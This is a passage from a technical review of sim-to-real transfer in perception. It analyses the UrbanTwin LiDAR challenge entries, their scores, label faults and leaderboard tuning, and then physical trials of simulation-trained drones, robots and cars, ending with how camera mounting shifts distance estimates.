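The teams in the previous section scored their own detectors on real scans whose labels they could see. The UrbanTwin Sim2Real LiDAR Challenge, which ran twice in 2026, is a stricter test because the organisers withhold the labels. Entrants train a detector only on synthetic scans of a real intersection, run it on 50 real scans from the same intersection and submit the predicted boxes.

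The organisers, Muhammad Shahbaz and Shaurya Agarwal of the University of Central Florida, build digital twins of intersections in CARLA. *High-Fidelity Digital Twins for Bridging the Sim2Real Gap in LiDAR-Based ITS Perception* (Shahbaz and Agarwal, 2025) presents such twins as a way to narrow the sim-to-real gap. But in their proposal for the competition's second edition, *UCF UrbanTwin Sim2Real LiDAR Challenge* (Shahbaz and Agarwal, 2026), they write that existing baselines have not closed the gap.

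### Rules and scoring

The challenge has two tracks, LUMPI and V2X-Real. LUMPI is a dataset from Hannover, Germany, that merges points from five roadside LiDARs at an intersection. The V2X-Real track uses scans from a roadside LiDAR in Los Angeles. The organisers supply a digital twin of each site with thousands of labelled synthetic scans, and entrants may change the scans or simulate their own.

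Entrants may not train on any real scans. In each track, they also may not do any kind of tuning on 100 real scans, which are the 50 test scans and another 50 that serve as a reference for realism. They may use the remaining public recordings, including the labels, to choose between models and to measure the sizes of real objects. They may also calibrate their simulator on unlabelled scans. This puts the entries at level 3 on the scale of real-data use. The organisers rely largely on a signed declaration to ensure compliance, though they planned to inspect the files of the ten best entries and require source code from the best three.

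The combined score is 0.6 × min(m/0.7, 1) + 0.4 × R. Here m is the mAP as a fraction, at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and R is a realism score from 0 to 1. For R, each entrant submits 50 synthetic scans, and the scoring program compares a sample of their points with points from the 50 hidden real scans. (AP and mAP below run from 0 to 100, as before.)

The first edition was part of the DriveX workshop at ECCV, a computer vision conference, and the second was part of the IEEE BigData Cup. Both seem to have used the same test scans, because entrants in both editions report the same 1,547 labelled boxes for V2X-Real. Cup entrants could also read reports from the first edition, so their scores were higher partly because this was a second attempt at the same test.

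### The scores

Three reports describe LUMPI entries from the ECCV edition. *Geometric Refinement and Distributional Alignment for Sim2Real Roadside LiDAR Detection* (Upganlawar, 2026) describes a solo entry that used a PointPillars detector. *Density-Aligned Synthetic Training and Class-aware Ensemble for Sim2Real Roadside LiDAR 3D Detection* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that combined several detectors. *UrbanTwin LUMPI Track* (2026), an anonymous team's model card, also describes a combination of several detectors, and claims third place. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (Chen and Kuo, 2026) describes how models trained on a single laptop graphics card won the Cup's LUMPI track.

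Upganlawar (2026) also entered the V2X-Real track at ECCV and reported the work in *Coordinate Frame Recovery, Per Class NMS and Null Return Modelling*. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) entered the same track and reported theirs in *Multi-source Collaborative Training and Class-aware Fusion for Sim2Real Roadside LiDAR 3D Detection*. Kumar and Soni (2026) shared first place in the Cup with the entry reported in *Winning Solution to UrbanTwin Sim2Real LiDAR Challenge 2026 (V2X-Real Track)*.

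| Track and edition | Entry | mAP | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUMPI, ECCV | *UrbanTwin LUMPI Track* | 11.8 | 0.906 |
| LUMPI, ECCV | Luo and colleagues | 12.6 | 0.904 |
| LUMPI, ECCV | Upganlawar | 13.3 | 0.913 |
| LUMPI, Cup | Chen and Kuo (first) | 20.5 | 0.947 |
| V2X-Real, ECCV | Upganlawar | 43.8 | 0.925 |
| V2X-Real, ECCV | Luo and colleagues | 45.2 | 0.887 |
| V2X-Real, Cup | Chen and Kuo (fifth) | 50.1 | 0.951 |
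| V2X-Real, Cup | Kumar and Soni (joint first) | 60.0 | 0.951 |

These accuracy figures don't measure the sim-to-real gap. None of the entrants reports a score for the same detector trained on real scans, so we can't tell how much of the missing accuracy comes from training in simulation and how much from the difficulty of the test.

### Why Hannover scores so much lower than Los Angeles

Chen and Kuo used much the same method on both tracks and scored 20.5 on the Hannover track and 50.1 on the other. Differences in the classes and labels explain much of the gap, so the scores alone don't show that the Hannover twin is far worse.

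Upganlawar reports AP for every class on both tracks, with the number of labelled boxes in the test scans.

| LUMPI class | AP | Boxes | V2X-Real class | AP | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 64.3 | 1,258 | Vehicle | 59.2 | 470 |
| Person | 14.9 | 512 | Pedestrian | 18.9 | 953 |
| Truck | 1.1 | 192 | Truck | 53.3 | 124 |
| Bicycle | 7.8 | 82 | | | |
| Van | 3.2 | 79 | | | |
| Motorcycle | 2.0 | 27 | | | |
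| Bus | 0.0 | 25 | | | |

The detector did slightly better on cars in Hannover (LUMPI) than on vehicles in Los Angeles (V2X-Real). Its LUMPI mean is low because cars are only one of seven equally weighted classes, and five of the other six score below 8. V2X-Real counts vans and buses as trucks, and cyclists as pedestrians, so confusing a van with a bus or a cyclist with a pedestrian doesn't lower a detector's score.

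The LUMPI labels are also inconsistent. Upganlawar inspected 11 objects labelled as buses. Only two were buses, and eight were the size of a bicycle or motorcycle. Chen and Kuo studied the labels of 100 real scans from the same recording session as the test scans. A third of the Person boxes were the size of a cyclist with a bicycle, and half of the Van boxes were the size of a car. About a fifth of the Car labels and over a third of the Truck labels contained no laser points at all, so no detector could have found those objects. Excluding the empty labels raised Chen and Kuo's mAP on these scans from 17.2 to 19.8.

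A detector trained on real LUMPI scans would also miss the empty boxes, but it could learn some of the annotators' habits, such as drawing a Person box around a whole bicycle. A simulator doesn't reproduce those habits unless someone programs it to.

The challenge scores are hard to compare with those in the previous section because the IoU thresholds differ. The challenge uses 0.5 for every class, while Marcus and colleagues' 64.3 on KITTI cars was measured at 0.7. At 0.7, Kumar and Soni's mAP falls from 60.0 to 26.5.

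### Objects that are too small and too sparse

Chen and Kuo argue that entrants should measure the twin before they tune the detector. In the Hannover twin, the laser points on a typical car span 3.4 by 1.4 metres and reach 1.2 metres above the ground. Label boxes for real cars measure 4.0 by 1.8 metres and are 1.5 metres high, though the twin's label boxes may also be somewhat larger than the points inside them. Real objects also have about twice as many points as simulated ones at the same distance.

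Suppose a detector trained on the twin draws a box of 3.4 by 1.4 metres centred on a real car. The box lies inside the true one, so seen from above the IoU is the ratio of the two areas, 4.76/7.20, or 0.66. With the heights included, it is the ratio of the volumes, 5.71/10.80, or 0.53. The detection still counts at a threshold of 0.5, but it would fail if the box were also 0.45 metres too far forward. A box of the right size could be 1.3 metres too far forward and still pass.

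Chen and Kuo enlarged the twin's objects, both points and boxes, to the median size of the real ones. They also thinned the training scans, because the twin's scans have about 220,000 points and the test scans have 50,000. Points on objects were 2.3 times as likely to be kept as other points. They then retrained three detectors. On real validation scans, Car AP rose from about 56 to about 63. Bicycle AP, which they give for two of the detectors, rose from about 4 to about 8. They made both changes at once, so it isn't clear whether size or density mattered more.

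The Los Angeles twin has a bigger error in its trucks, which have a median length of 5.2 metres, compared with 7.8 metres for real ones. Enlarging the predicted truck boxes, without retraining, raised truck AP on the test scans by 7.6 points. Upganlawar gained 11.3 points from a similar correction to truck length. Kumar and Soni, who simulated their own scenes, had the opposite problem. Their simulated trucks were about 8.5 metres long, so they shortened some of them because the real trucks and vans in their labelled scans were typically about 6 metres long. Truck size therefore has to be checked separately for each simulator, and even the real target size is uncertain with so few trucks at one intersection.

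### Missing pedestrians and street clutter

According to Chen and Kuo, neither twin contains any walking pedestrians, and the Hannover twin has no Person labels at all. Chen and Kuo, like Upganlawar, therefore added simulated people to the training scans. Luo and colleagues count 20,600 pedestrian labels in their Los Angeles twin, but the labelled objects have a median length of 1.84 metres and are probably cyclists, who are classed as pedestrians in V2X-Real.

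Real pedestrians in the Los Angeles data are about 0.74 metres long. Luo and colleagues calculate that a box the size of the twin's pedestrians can't exceed an IoU of about 0.35 with a real pedestrian, even if perfectly centred. Training on the twin's pedestrians therefore gave a pedestrian AP of zero in their local test. The AP rose to 14.2 after they shrank the twin's pedestrians and removed some of their points.

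Chen and Kuo built new pedestrian models out of simple rounded shapes in a walking pose. They kept only the points on the side facing the sensor and thinned them to match real point counts at each distance. On the 100 Hannover scans, their final system reached a Person AP of 37.1. Adding groups of two to five people who partly hide each other raised pedestrian AP on the Los Angeles test scans by 2.5 points.

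Even when a detector finds a pedestrian, its box often overlaps the true box too little to count. In Upganlawar's Hannover validation scans, the detector found 86% of people at an IoU of 0.25, but the median overlap was 0.46, just below the required 0.5. Moving the centre of each box to the centre of the laser points inside it raised Person AP on the test server from 3.5 to 6.5. The same change lowered car AP by 63 points, because the laser hits only the near sides of a car, and the centre of those points is about 0.8 metres from the car's centre.

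In the V2X-Real report, Upganlawar writes that relaxing the overlap limit in non-maximum suppression for pedestrians alone raised overall mAP from 7.5 to 43.0, but this claim doesn't hold up. Detectors often produce several boxes for one object, and non-maximum suppression deletes any box that overlaps a higher-scoring one by more than the limit. With three classes, a change in one can raise the mean by at most 33 points, less than the reported gain of 35.5. When Upganlawar later restored the strict limit, pedestrian AP fell by only 0.3 points. The strict limit may delete some correct boxes when pedestrians stand close together, but something else must have caused most of the gain.

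The twins also lack bollards, bins, sign posts, shrubs and parked bicycles. In the Los Angeles validation scans, two thirds of the pedestrian boxes that Chen and Kuo's detector predicted with high confidence were on such objects. They added eight kinds of unlabeled clutter to the training scans so that the detector would learn to treat it as background. In Hannover, the first detector trained this way raised Person AP by 6.2 points on the validation scans but by only 0.9 on the test scans.

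A remedy that worked better uses the fact that sign posts stay in place while people move. Chen and Kuo ran the detector on unlabelled real scans and recorded the spots where it reported a person in at least half of them. They then lowered the score of any new detection at those spots, which raised Person AP on the test scans by 4.1 points and Bicycle AP by 2.2.

### Tilted ground and a shifted coordinate frame

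The biggest well-documented gain in detection came from levelling the ground in the real scans. Kumar and Soni trained on scans with perfectly level ground, but the Los Angeles sensor leans by about 6.5 degrees, which moves the road up or down by about 4.6 metres at a distance of 40 metres. They therefore fit a plane to the ground in each real scan and rotate the scan until the plane is level. On an early set of real validation scans, this raised mAP from 15.8 to 37.2, while repeated training runs differed by only about 3 points.

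A tilted sensor is not hard to simulate, so most of this gain comes from correcting an oversight in the training data. It also shows how badly a LiDAR detector can fail when the sensor is mounted at a different angle than in training.

Chen and Kuo found a different error in the Hannover twin, which was displaced from the real sensor's coordinates by 1.25 metres along one axis and 0.25 metres along the other. They moved it back but don't report how much this helped on its own. The shift moves the points and the labels equally, so a detector trained on the displaced twin would still learn to put boxes around the points. It probably affects the realism score more, because the score compares positions directly.

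A coordinate error with a larger effect had nothing to do with simulation. Upganlawar's first serious entries for Los Angeles scored zero on all three classes because the organisers' labels used world coordinates while the test scans used sensor coordinates. Converting the boxes to world coordinates raised the mAP from 0 to 19.0. The organisers then corrected the labels, but the fault returned in the final phase. Upganlawar pointed out that identical boxes had previously scored above zero, which showed that the fault was on the server, and the organisers rescored the affected entries. A team testing on its own might easily have blamed its simulator for the zero scores.

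### Empty returns stored as points

The V2X-Real files store each laser pulse that produced no echo as the point (0, 0, 0), the position of the sensor, while the synthetic scans had no such points. Upganlawar found that these points make up about 31% of the real point cloud, and Kumar and Soni found the same share within the scoring range.

This hurt the realism score badly. One of its four parts is the earth mover's distance, the average distance points must move to turn one cloud into another. Upganlawar's synthetic scans were 1.94 metres from real ones, compared with 0.77 metres between two sets of real scans. Adding points at the origin, along with a vertical correction and a better selection of scans, raised realism from 0.880 to 0.922. Realism was highest with 23% empty points, below the true 31%, so by then Upganlawar was fitting the score rather than copying the sensor.

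Kumar and Soni also added empty returns to their training scans. They measured how often each beam direction came back empty in unlabelled real scans, and used the same recordings to reproduce the typical distance of the background in each direction. This comes close to level 6, because the background is a kind of reconstruction from real scans. They don't separately report how empty returns affected detection, so the only measured benefit is in realism.

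### High realism without realistic objects

Chen and Kuo showed that the realism score depends little on objects. Random scans from the Hannover twin score 0.589. To raise this score, they divided the intersection into columns 1 metre square, each with 25 height layers, and measured the share of points from unlabelled real scans in each cell. They then filled each cell to match the density in the real scans. Where the twin had too few points for a cell, they added the missing ones at random positions inside it.

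The result scored 0.947, while real scans compared with other real scans scored 0.949. Only about 29% of the points came from the twin, and the rest were random. The method needs no model of a car or a person, because the score depends on roughly where the points lie when all 50 scans are pooled.

The detectors were not trained on these scans, but the scans still added 0.14 to the combined score, as much as 17 more points of mAP would have. Higher realism also does not always come with better detection. Among the V2X-Real entries in the ECCV edition, Luo and colleagues had lower realism than Upganlawar but a higher mAP.

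### Validation gains that shrank on the test

Entrants could measure each change on labelled real scans before submitting it, but many of the gains were smaller on the test scans. Chen and Kuo list the effects of their main changes on both sets of scans, in points of AP.

| Change | Class | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real car size and corrected height | LUMPI Car | +4.1 | +2.7 |
| Lower scores where detections recur | LUMPI Person | +8.6 | +4.1 |
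| Lower scores where detections recur | LUMPI Bicycle | +9.2 | +2.2 |
| Van, bus and truck boxes copied into Car | LUMPI Car | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Larger truck boxes | V2X-Real Truck | +17 | +7.6 |
| Simulated crowds | V2X-Real Pedestrian | +1.9 | +2.5 |
| Truck length fitted to validation trucks | LUMPI Truck | +9.6 | −2.1 |

Corrections for general differences between the twin and reality typically kept a quarter to three quarters of their validation gain. Fitting truck length reduced accuracy because the validation scans contain only a handful of different trucks, each of which appears in many scans. Kumar and Soni had a similar problem in Los Angeles, where a single parked object inflated their truck scores.

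Upganlawar measured four corrections to box geometry on the Hannover data, and they kept 39%, 39%, 81% and 59% of their gains on the test. Adjustments to confidence scores kept only about 13%. For bicycles, two changes had opposite effects on the validation scans and the test. One of them gained 0.5 points on the validation scans and lost 2.7 on the test.

Faults in the validation data caused some of these errors. The Van labels in Upganlawar's first validation set had the dimensions of pedestrians. Luo and colleagues used 150 real scans with no labelled vans, so their automatic selection procedure dropped the class. They also measured an mAP of 14.6 on scans with the full 215,000 points and 13.2 on the same scans thinned to the test density.

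Synthetic validation data were no better at predicting performance on real scans. Upganlawar trained small networks to correct the position and size of boxes. The networks removed 75% to 88% of the error on synthetic data but barely changed the AP on real scans.

Chen and Kuo got the closest match between validation and test when they validated on scans from the same recording session, some only three frames away from a forbidden one. With those scans, about 85% of the validation gain from the last round of changes carried over to the test. But scans so close in time show largely the same road users, so the match is weak evidence of how the detector would do on another day.

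### Tuning on the leaderboard and on one site

Entrants could not see the test labels, but they could see their scores. In the ECCV edition, Upganlawar submitted 37 LUMPI entries during the development phase and picked the best-scoring version for each class. The server had already scored every part of the final entry, so Upganlawar predicted its mAP to four decimal places. In the Cup, too, both phases used the same 50 test scans. When a class has only 25 or 27 boxes, which version scores best is largely a matter of luck.

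Some of the gains also come from the way AP is calculated. Extra low-confidence boxes barely lower it, so Chen and Kuo copied van, bus and truck boxes into the Car class, and Kumar and Soni surrounded each pedestrian box with variants of slightly different size and position. The *UrbanTwin LUMPI Track* team submitted 33,912 motorcycle boxes for 27 real motorcycles. A traffic-monitoring system would have to discard nearly all such boxes before acting on the output, and none of the teams reports how many correct detections and false alarms would remain.

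The most useful repairs also depend on a fixed sensor. The map of recurring false detections, the density grid and the background model work only at the intersection where they were made. A vehicle constantly passes new sign posts, so it can't build such a map before it needs one. Kumar and Soni have not yet tested their calibration on another roadside LiDAR, and they list doing so with less real data as future work.

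## Trials on real vehicles, drones and robots

Every result so far in this report, except those from Tobin and colleagues' grasping robot, has come from comparing a model's output with labels. In a physical trial, a machine moves according to the output, and researchers count collisions and completed runs.

Most networks in these trials turn a camera image directly into a direction of travel or a steering angle, instead of drawing boxes around objects or estimating distances. Their trials therefore test perception together with part of the control system.

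### A drone in office corridors

Sadeghi and Levine (2016), in *CAD2RL*, trained a network to fly a small drone through corridors with a single colour camera. The network divides the image into a grid of 41 by 41 cells and scores how safe it would be to fly towards each one. The drone then heads for the best cell at a constant speed. Training had two stages:

1. The network learned to predict whether an obstacle lay within 1 metre in each direction. The simulator supplied the answers.
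2. From each simulated position, the program tried every direction in turn, flew on for a few steps and recorded how close the drone came to an obstacle. The network learned to predict these outcomes.

The simulator contained 24 corridors with random lights, 21 kinds of furniture and 200 wall textures. Sadeghi and Levine say they used no real images in training. Their network uses the standard VGG16 design, and they mention ImageNet weights only for a competing method, so this appears to be a rare level 1 result on the scale of real-data use.

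CAD2RL compared its full method with a network that had only the first stage of training, using Parrot Bebop drones flown in two university buildings in Berkeley.

| Building | Training | Distance flown (metres) | Collisions | Metres per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cory Hall | First stage only | 162 | 13 | 12.5 |
| Cory Hall | Both stages | 164 | 6 | 27.3 |
| Sutardja Dai Hall | First stage only | 53 | 7 | 7.6 |
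| Sutardja Dai Hall | Both stages | 55 | 4 | 13.7 |

The full method had 10 collisions in total and the simpler one had 20. With so few collisions, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The trial did not include a network trained on real images for comparison.

The drone flew at about 0.23 metres per second, far below walking pace, and still hit something every two minutes in Cory Hall and every minute in Sutardja Dai Hall. Sutardja Dai Hall has narrower corridors, glossy blank walls and stronger air currents.

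The network performed much better in simulated flights than in real ones. Sadeghi and Levine also tested it in a textured 3D scan of a Cory Hall corridor, where about 40% of flights covered 1.2 kilometres without a collision. Air currents pushed the real drone off course, so perception errors do not account for the whole difference.

In one crash, the drone flew into a glass door, clearly because the door reflected the corridor behind it. The simulator had contained no reflective doors.

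Sadeghi and Levine compared types of simulated images by training networks on them to mark free space, then testing the networks on 620 real images with measured depth. The network trained on randomised corridors beat one trained on renders of the Cory Hall scan, even though the test images came from Cory Hall and Sutardja Dai Hall. They conclude that varied images can be better than realistic ones for training. However, the scan covered only one building and the randomised set used nine floor plans, so variety of layout may explain part of the result.

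### A drone flying through gates

In *Deep Drone Racing* (2019), Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues had a quadrotor fly through a series of gates. Their network receives a colour image of 300 by 200 pixels and outputs a point in the image to fly towards and a speed. Conventional software then plans a short path and controls the motors. This division matters because a network that controlled the drone's rotation directly never passed more than one gate, even in simulation.

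The network learned by imitating a program that knew the position of every gate and computed an ideal path around the track. It was trained to predict, from each image, a point further along that path. In simulation, the partly trained network flew the drone, and the program took over and steered back whenever the drone strayed too far from the path. The limit was half a metre at first. The images from these recoveries were added to the training set. This method is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation.

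Running DAgger on a real drone would cause crashes, so Loquercio and colleagues collected real training images by carrying the drone around the track by hand. They gathered 25,000 images for a track with fixed gates.

For the transfer test, the researchers randomised the simulated surroundings, using 30 textures for the background and floor, 10 mostly red or orange textures for the gates, five gate shapes and varied lighting. Without varied backgrounds, the network failed to pass a single gate in new simulated surroundings.

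Loquercio and colleagues report that, on real tracks, the simulation-trained network performed about as well as one trained on real images and coped better with changes in lighting and visual distractions. In conditions new to the networks, domain randomisation improved real flights by up to 36% over the team's earlier, track-specific system.

This is stronger evidence than the corridor flights because it includes a network trained on real images. But the task was easier, because the gates had a distinctive colour and the approximate track layout stayed the same throughout training, which removed much of the content gap. The real transfer flights were at 2 metres per second, so they don't show that the network would work at racing speed.

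### Depth as an intermediate input

Both of these drones relied on colour images, so their networks had to learn to ignore paint and lighting. A network can use a depth map instead. A red wall and a white wall at the same distance produce almost the same depth map, so the simulator doesn't have to get their colours right.

Real stereo depth maps have faults such as holes on blank walls and blurred branches, while a simulator can output perfect depth. A network trained on perfect maps may treat a hole in a real one as free space. The remedy is to reproduce the faults:

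1. Render the scene from two virtual cameras with the same spacing as the real ones.
2. Run a stereo-matching program on the two images, as the drone will do in flight.
3. Train the network on the resulting map, including its holes and errors.

The network's input then contains similar errors in simulation and in flight. Textures still affect the result because stereo matching depends on them, but the rendered images only have to produce matching errors in roughly the right places. This is much easier than making the images look like photographs, and stereo matching itself transfers well from simulated to real images.

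Loquercio and Kaufmann used this approach with other colleagues in *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021). They trained a network only in simulation, with simulated depth noise, and flew a drone through forests, over snow and among collapsed buildings, none of which it had encountered before. This worked for solid obstacles, but depth would help less with the glass door in Berkeley, because a stereo matcher can match the reflection and return the distance to the reflected corridor.

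A robot with one camera can also use a neural network to estimate depth. *RVN-Bench* (Lee, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulation with an indoor robot that had to reach a series of goals without hitting anything. The table shows results in 50 simulated interiors not used in training.

| Input | Goals reached per episode | Collisions per kilometre |
|---|---|---|
| Colour image | 13.9 | 8.7 |
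| Colour image and depth from Depth Anything V2 | 20.8 | 3.6 |
| Colour image and exact depth | 23.0 | 1.8 |

Predicted depth gave most of the benefit of exact depth. The depth network had learned from real photographs (level 4). Lee and colleagues did not run this version on a physical robot, so the table shows that depth helps with avoiding obstacles but does not show whether it narrows the sim-to-real gap.

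### A Jackal robot trained on simulated or real recordings

Lee and colleagues ran their physical trial on a Jackal, a small four-wheeled robot, with a colour camera 60 centimetres above the ground. They trained the same navigation network, a version of NoMaD, on three sets of recordings. The real set combined four public datasets. The simulated set came from 800 digital interiors based on real buildings (level 6).

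Each network had 20 attempts, 15 in offices and five in a house, with up to five goals per attempt. All of these places were new to the networks.

| Training data | Hours | Attempts that reached the first goal | Goals reached in total | Collisions per kilometre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 54 | 6 of 20 | 6 | 223.5 |
| Simulated | 828 | 12 of 20 | 21 | 196.4 |
| Both | 882 | 15 of 20 | 26 | 191.4 |

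The simulation-trained network reached the first goal twice as often as the real-trained one. If the attempts were independent, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in nine.

The result is also weak evidence about whether a simulated image is as useful as a real one, because the datasets differed in other ways. The simulated set was 15 times as large, and its virtual camera sat at the same height as the robot's, while the real recordings came from several projects with different equipment. The comparison is still realistic for a team that has only public recordings, and for that team simulation appears to be the better choice.

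None of the three networks was safe. The simulation-trained network's collision rate was only 12% lower than the real-trained one's, although Lee and colleagues call it substantially lower, and the robot still hit something about every 5 metres. In simulated test scenes, the same kind of network had one collision every 32 metres (31 per kilometre). Its success rate for the first goal fell much less, from 75% in simulation to 60% in reality, so the success rate alone would not show most of the deterioration.

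### Training in a copy of the robot's workplace

In *ReaDy-Go*, Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained a wheeled robot for particular places rather than for buildings in general. They filmed an outdoor area, a lobby and a library for about six minutes each and reconstructed them by Gaussian splatting, which adjusts many small, coloured, partly transparent ellipsoids until they reproduce the video frames.

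They added moving people, also reconstructed from real video, to these scenes. In each scene, a planning program that was given the position of everything drove a simulated robot through 400 episodes. The network learned to imitate the robot's speed and turning from the colour images, the robot's previous movement and the relative position of the goal. These networks are at level 6, and they were tested in the same places that had been reconstructed, which removes most of the content gap.

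The real robot made ten attempts in each place with no moving people and ten more with one or two people walking about. It had 50 seconds to come within 1 metre of the goal without a collision. Yoo and colleagues compared their network with Vid2Sim, which also uses reconstructed scenes but fills them with people from a game engine, and with ViNT, a general navigation network trained on real recordings. The table shows the combined results for the three places.

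| Network | Success without moving people | Success with moving people |
|---|---|---|
| ReaDy-Go | 29 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Vid2Sim | 25 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| ViNT | 19 of 30 | 9 of 30 |

For the comparison with Vid2Sim, Yoo and colleagues used the same network design, planning program and walking paths for both systems, and only the appearance of the simulated people differed. The more realistic people seem to have helped, which fits the gains Lu and colleagues got from making CARLA videos look real. The comparison with ViNT is less controlled because ViNT steers towards a photograph of the goal, while the other two systems receive the goal's relative position.

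ReaDy-Go's success rates were about as high in reality as in simulation, where they averaged 91% without moving people and 79% with them. But ten attempts per setting are too few to rule out a considerable gap, since a robot that fails one time in four would still complete ten attempts in a row about 6% of the time.

Networks did much better in places they had been trained on. Yoo and colleagues trained another network on all three places together and tested it in a fourth, where it succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts when no people were moving around and 5 of 10 when they were. For a robot that will stay in one building, the better result is worth recording six minutes of video. A road vehicle can't rely on this approach unless someone has filmed and reconstructed its whole route.

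### Cars that drove after training in simulation

Experiments with cars are often labelled "sim-to-real" even though their perception was trained on real images. This can happen when perception and driving are trained separately. *Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels*, by Bewley, Rigley and colleagues, cites a 2018 system by Müller and colleagues that chose its path from a segmented image instead of the camera image. The driving part was trained in simulation and then controlled a small robotic truck, but the segmentation network was trained on labelled images of real streets rather than in simulation.

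In 2018, Bewley and colleagues at the self-driving company Wayve trained a network to steer a car along a lane without needing labels for real images. They used 60,014 simulated images labelled with the correct steering angle and 57,916 unlabelled real images. The network has separate encoders for simulated and real images, but both are trained to produce the same internal code for a scene. One part of the network uses this code to reconstruct the image in either style, and another uses it to predict the steering angle. One training objective is that an image translated into the other style and back should match the original.

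At test time, the car uses the encoder for real images and the steering part, which learned only from simulated labels. The method doesn't count as simulation-only training because the encoder learned from real recordings, which came from the test road, a private lane 250 metres long.

The researchers drove the car at 10 kilometres per hour with no other traffic and recorded how often the safety driver had to intervene. They also measured the steering error on recorded real images, on a scale where full lock is 1. The balanced error gives bends as much weight as straight stretches.

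| Method | Metres per intervention | Steering error | Balanced steering error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always steer straight ahead | 23 | 0.019 | 0.093 |
| Simulated images only | 9 | 0.265 | 0.272 |
| Real images translated to simulated style while driving | 10 | 0.261 | 0.234 |
| Training images translated to real style | 28 | 0.059 | 0.045 |
| Aligned internal features | 15 | 0.032 | 0.071 |
| Joint translation and steering | No intervention in 3 km | 0.081 | 0.087 |

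The network trained only on simulated images did worse than always steering straight ahead. It is a weak example of simulation-only training, though, because Bewley and colleagues deliberately kept the weather and time of day constant and relied on translation to reduce the difference between simulated and real images. Both drone teams had varied the appearance of their scenes widely. The 3 kilometres without an intervention equal 12 trips along the same lane, so they show that the car could follow this lane but not how it would handle another.

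The joint method also followed lanes on quiet streets in Cambridge, England, but Bewley and colleagues give no intervention rate for these drives.

Real images play a similar part in a much newer system. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) trained a driving network in a simulated world where vehicles and pedestrians are boxes, lane markings are flat strips and traffic lights are small spheres. This simplicity makes the simulator fast. The network trained for 150 million steps, with copies of itself driving the other vehicles.

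The network then had to learn to read real camera images. For each real image in the training set, Rowe and colleagues rendered the same moment in the box world, using the recorded positions of roads and objects. They froze the planning part of the network and trained the perception part until real images produced nearly the same internal features and planned path as the rendered ones. The perception part was therefore trained using real images with labelled surroundings, although the planning was learned in simulation.

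Rowe and colleagues' network scored 38.5 on HUGSIM, a simulator built from reconstructions of real streets, compared with 35.7 for the same design trained on human driving. In a simpler version of the network, the score fell from 33.2 to 18.5 without matching the internal features. They did not test on a physical car, so their results concern driving in simulation with realistic images.

### How a completed drive can hide perception errors

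A car that steers by camera constantly corrects itself. If it drifts left, the next image shows the lane further to the right, and the network steers back. This is called closed-loop control because each action changes the next input.

A simplified model shows what this does to errors. Let y be the car's distance from the centre of the lane and e the error in the network's estimate of y. Suppose that with each image the car corrects a tenth of the offset it perceives, so the next offset is y − 0.1(y + e). The result depends on the kind of error:

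- **Random errors mostly cancel out.** If e varies independently from image to image with a standard deviation of 50 centimetres, the car wanders with a standard deviation of only about 11 centimetres.
- **A constant error becomes a constant offset.** If e is always 50 centimetres, the car drives steadily 50 centimetres off centre. A car 1.8 metres wide in a 3-metre lane has 60 centimetres to spare on each side, so it still completes the drive.
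- **An error that grows with the offset can build up.** If e is −1.5y, the network perceives the offset on the wrong side, and every correction makes it 5% larger. An offset of 10 centimetres grows to 60 centimetres within 37 images, just over a second at 30 images per second.

A network trained only on good driving gets few images from the edge of the lane, so it may fail to steer back when the car drifts there. Simulation can supply these images without anyone having to swerve on purpose on a real road. Bewley and colleagues added random disturbances to the simulated driver's steering, so that the car weaved within its lane and the training images showed how to recover.

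Rowe and colleagues tested the effect of this practice by changing only the training in simulation and keeping the network design and the adaptation to real images the same. A network that learned from recorded examples, without experiencing the results of its own errors, scored 18.6 on HUGSIM. One that practised with DAgger scored 30.1, and letting it control all the vehicles during training raised the score to 33.2. A good driving score can therefore reflect skill at recovering from errors rather than accurate perception.

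Accuracy on recorded images does not reliably predict how well a model drives. In Bewley and colleagues' test, always steering straight had the lowest ordinary error because most of the road was nearly straight. The method with the lowest balanced error needed an intervention every 28 metres, while the method that needed none had the third-lowest balanced error. Methods with very large errors drove poorly, but among the others, lower error did not reliably mean better driving.

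A slow vehicle also has more chances to correct an error. At 10 kilometres per hour and 30 images per second, Wayve's car moved 9 centimetres between images, but at a motorway speed of 130 kilometres per hour it would move 1.2 metres. Loquercio and colleagues found that one of their larger networks was more accurate on recorded images than a smaller one but flew worse at high speed in simulation, because it took longer to process each image.

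A drive also tests only the hazards the vehicle meets. Wayve's rural lane had no other traffic, so a network that couldn't detect pedestrians could have completed the same 3 kilometres. On the Cambridge streets, the researchers could inspect some errors by having the network translate the camera image into the simulator's style. In some cases, the translation turned a car into part of the footpath, and the safety driver had to intervene.

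## Tests with a different sensor, mounting or vehicle

When a simulation-trained model is tested on real data, the sensor, its mounting or the vehicle often differs from the simulated one too. Such differences also reduce the accuracy of models trained on real data. *Multimodal 3D Object Detection on Unseen Domains* (Hegde, Lohit and colleagues, 2025) points out that detectors often lose accuracy when moved between LiDAR datasets, which differ in point density, range and object size. A low score on a new vehicle therefore doesn't by itself show that training in simulation caused the problem.

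### How a moved camera shifts distances

If a pinhole camera points straight ahead from a height h above a flat road, a point on the road at distance Z appears y = fh/Z pixels below the centre of the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000 and h = 1.5 metres, the bottom edge of a car 30 metres away lies 50 pixels below the centre. A network trained only with this camera can learn the shortcut Z = 1,500/y, which works for every car in its training set.

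The table shows what the shortcut gives for the same car when one property of the camera changes and the network doesn't know.

| Camera | Bottom edge of the car (pixels below centre) | Estimated distance (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 50 | 30 |
| Focal length of 800 pixels | 40 | 37.5 |
| 1.78 metres above the road | 59 | 25 |
| 2.25 metres above the road | 75 | 20 |
| Tilted down by 1 degree | 33 | 46 |
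| Tilted up by 1 degree | 68 | 22 |

A change in camera height or focal length scales all estimated distances by the same factor, but a tilt causes proportionally larger errors at long range. Tilting the camera down by 1 degree makes a car at 10 metres appear to be at 11.3 metres, and one at 30 metres appear to be at 46 metres.

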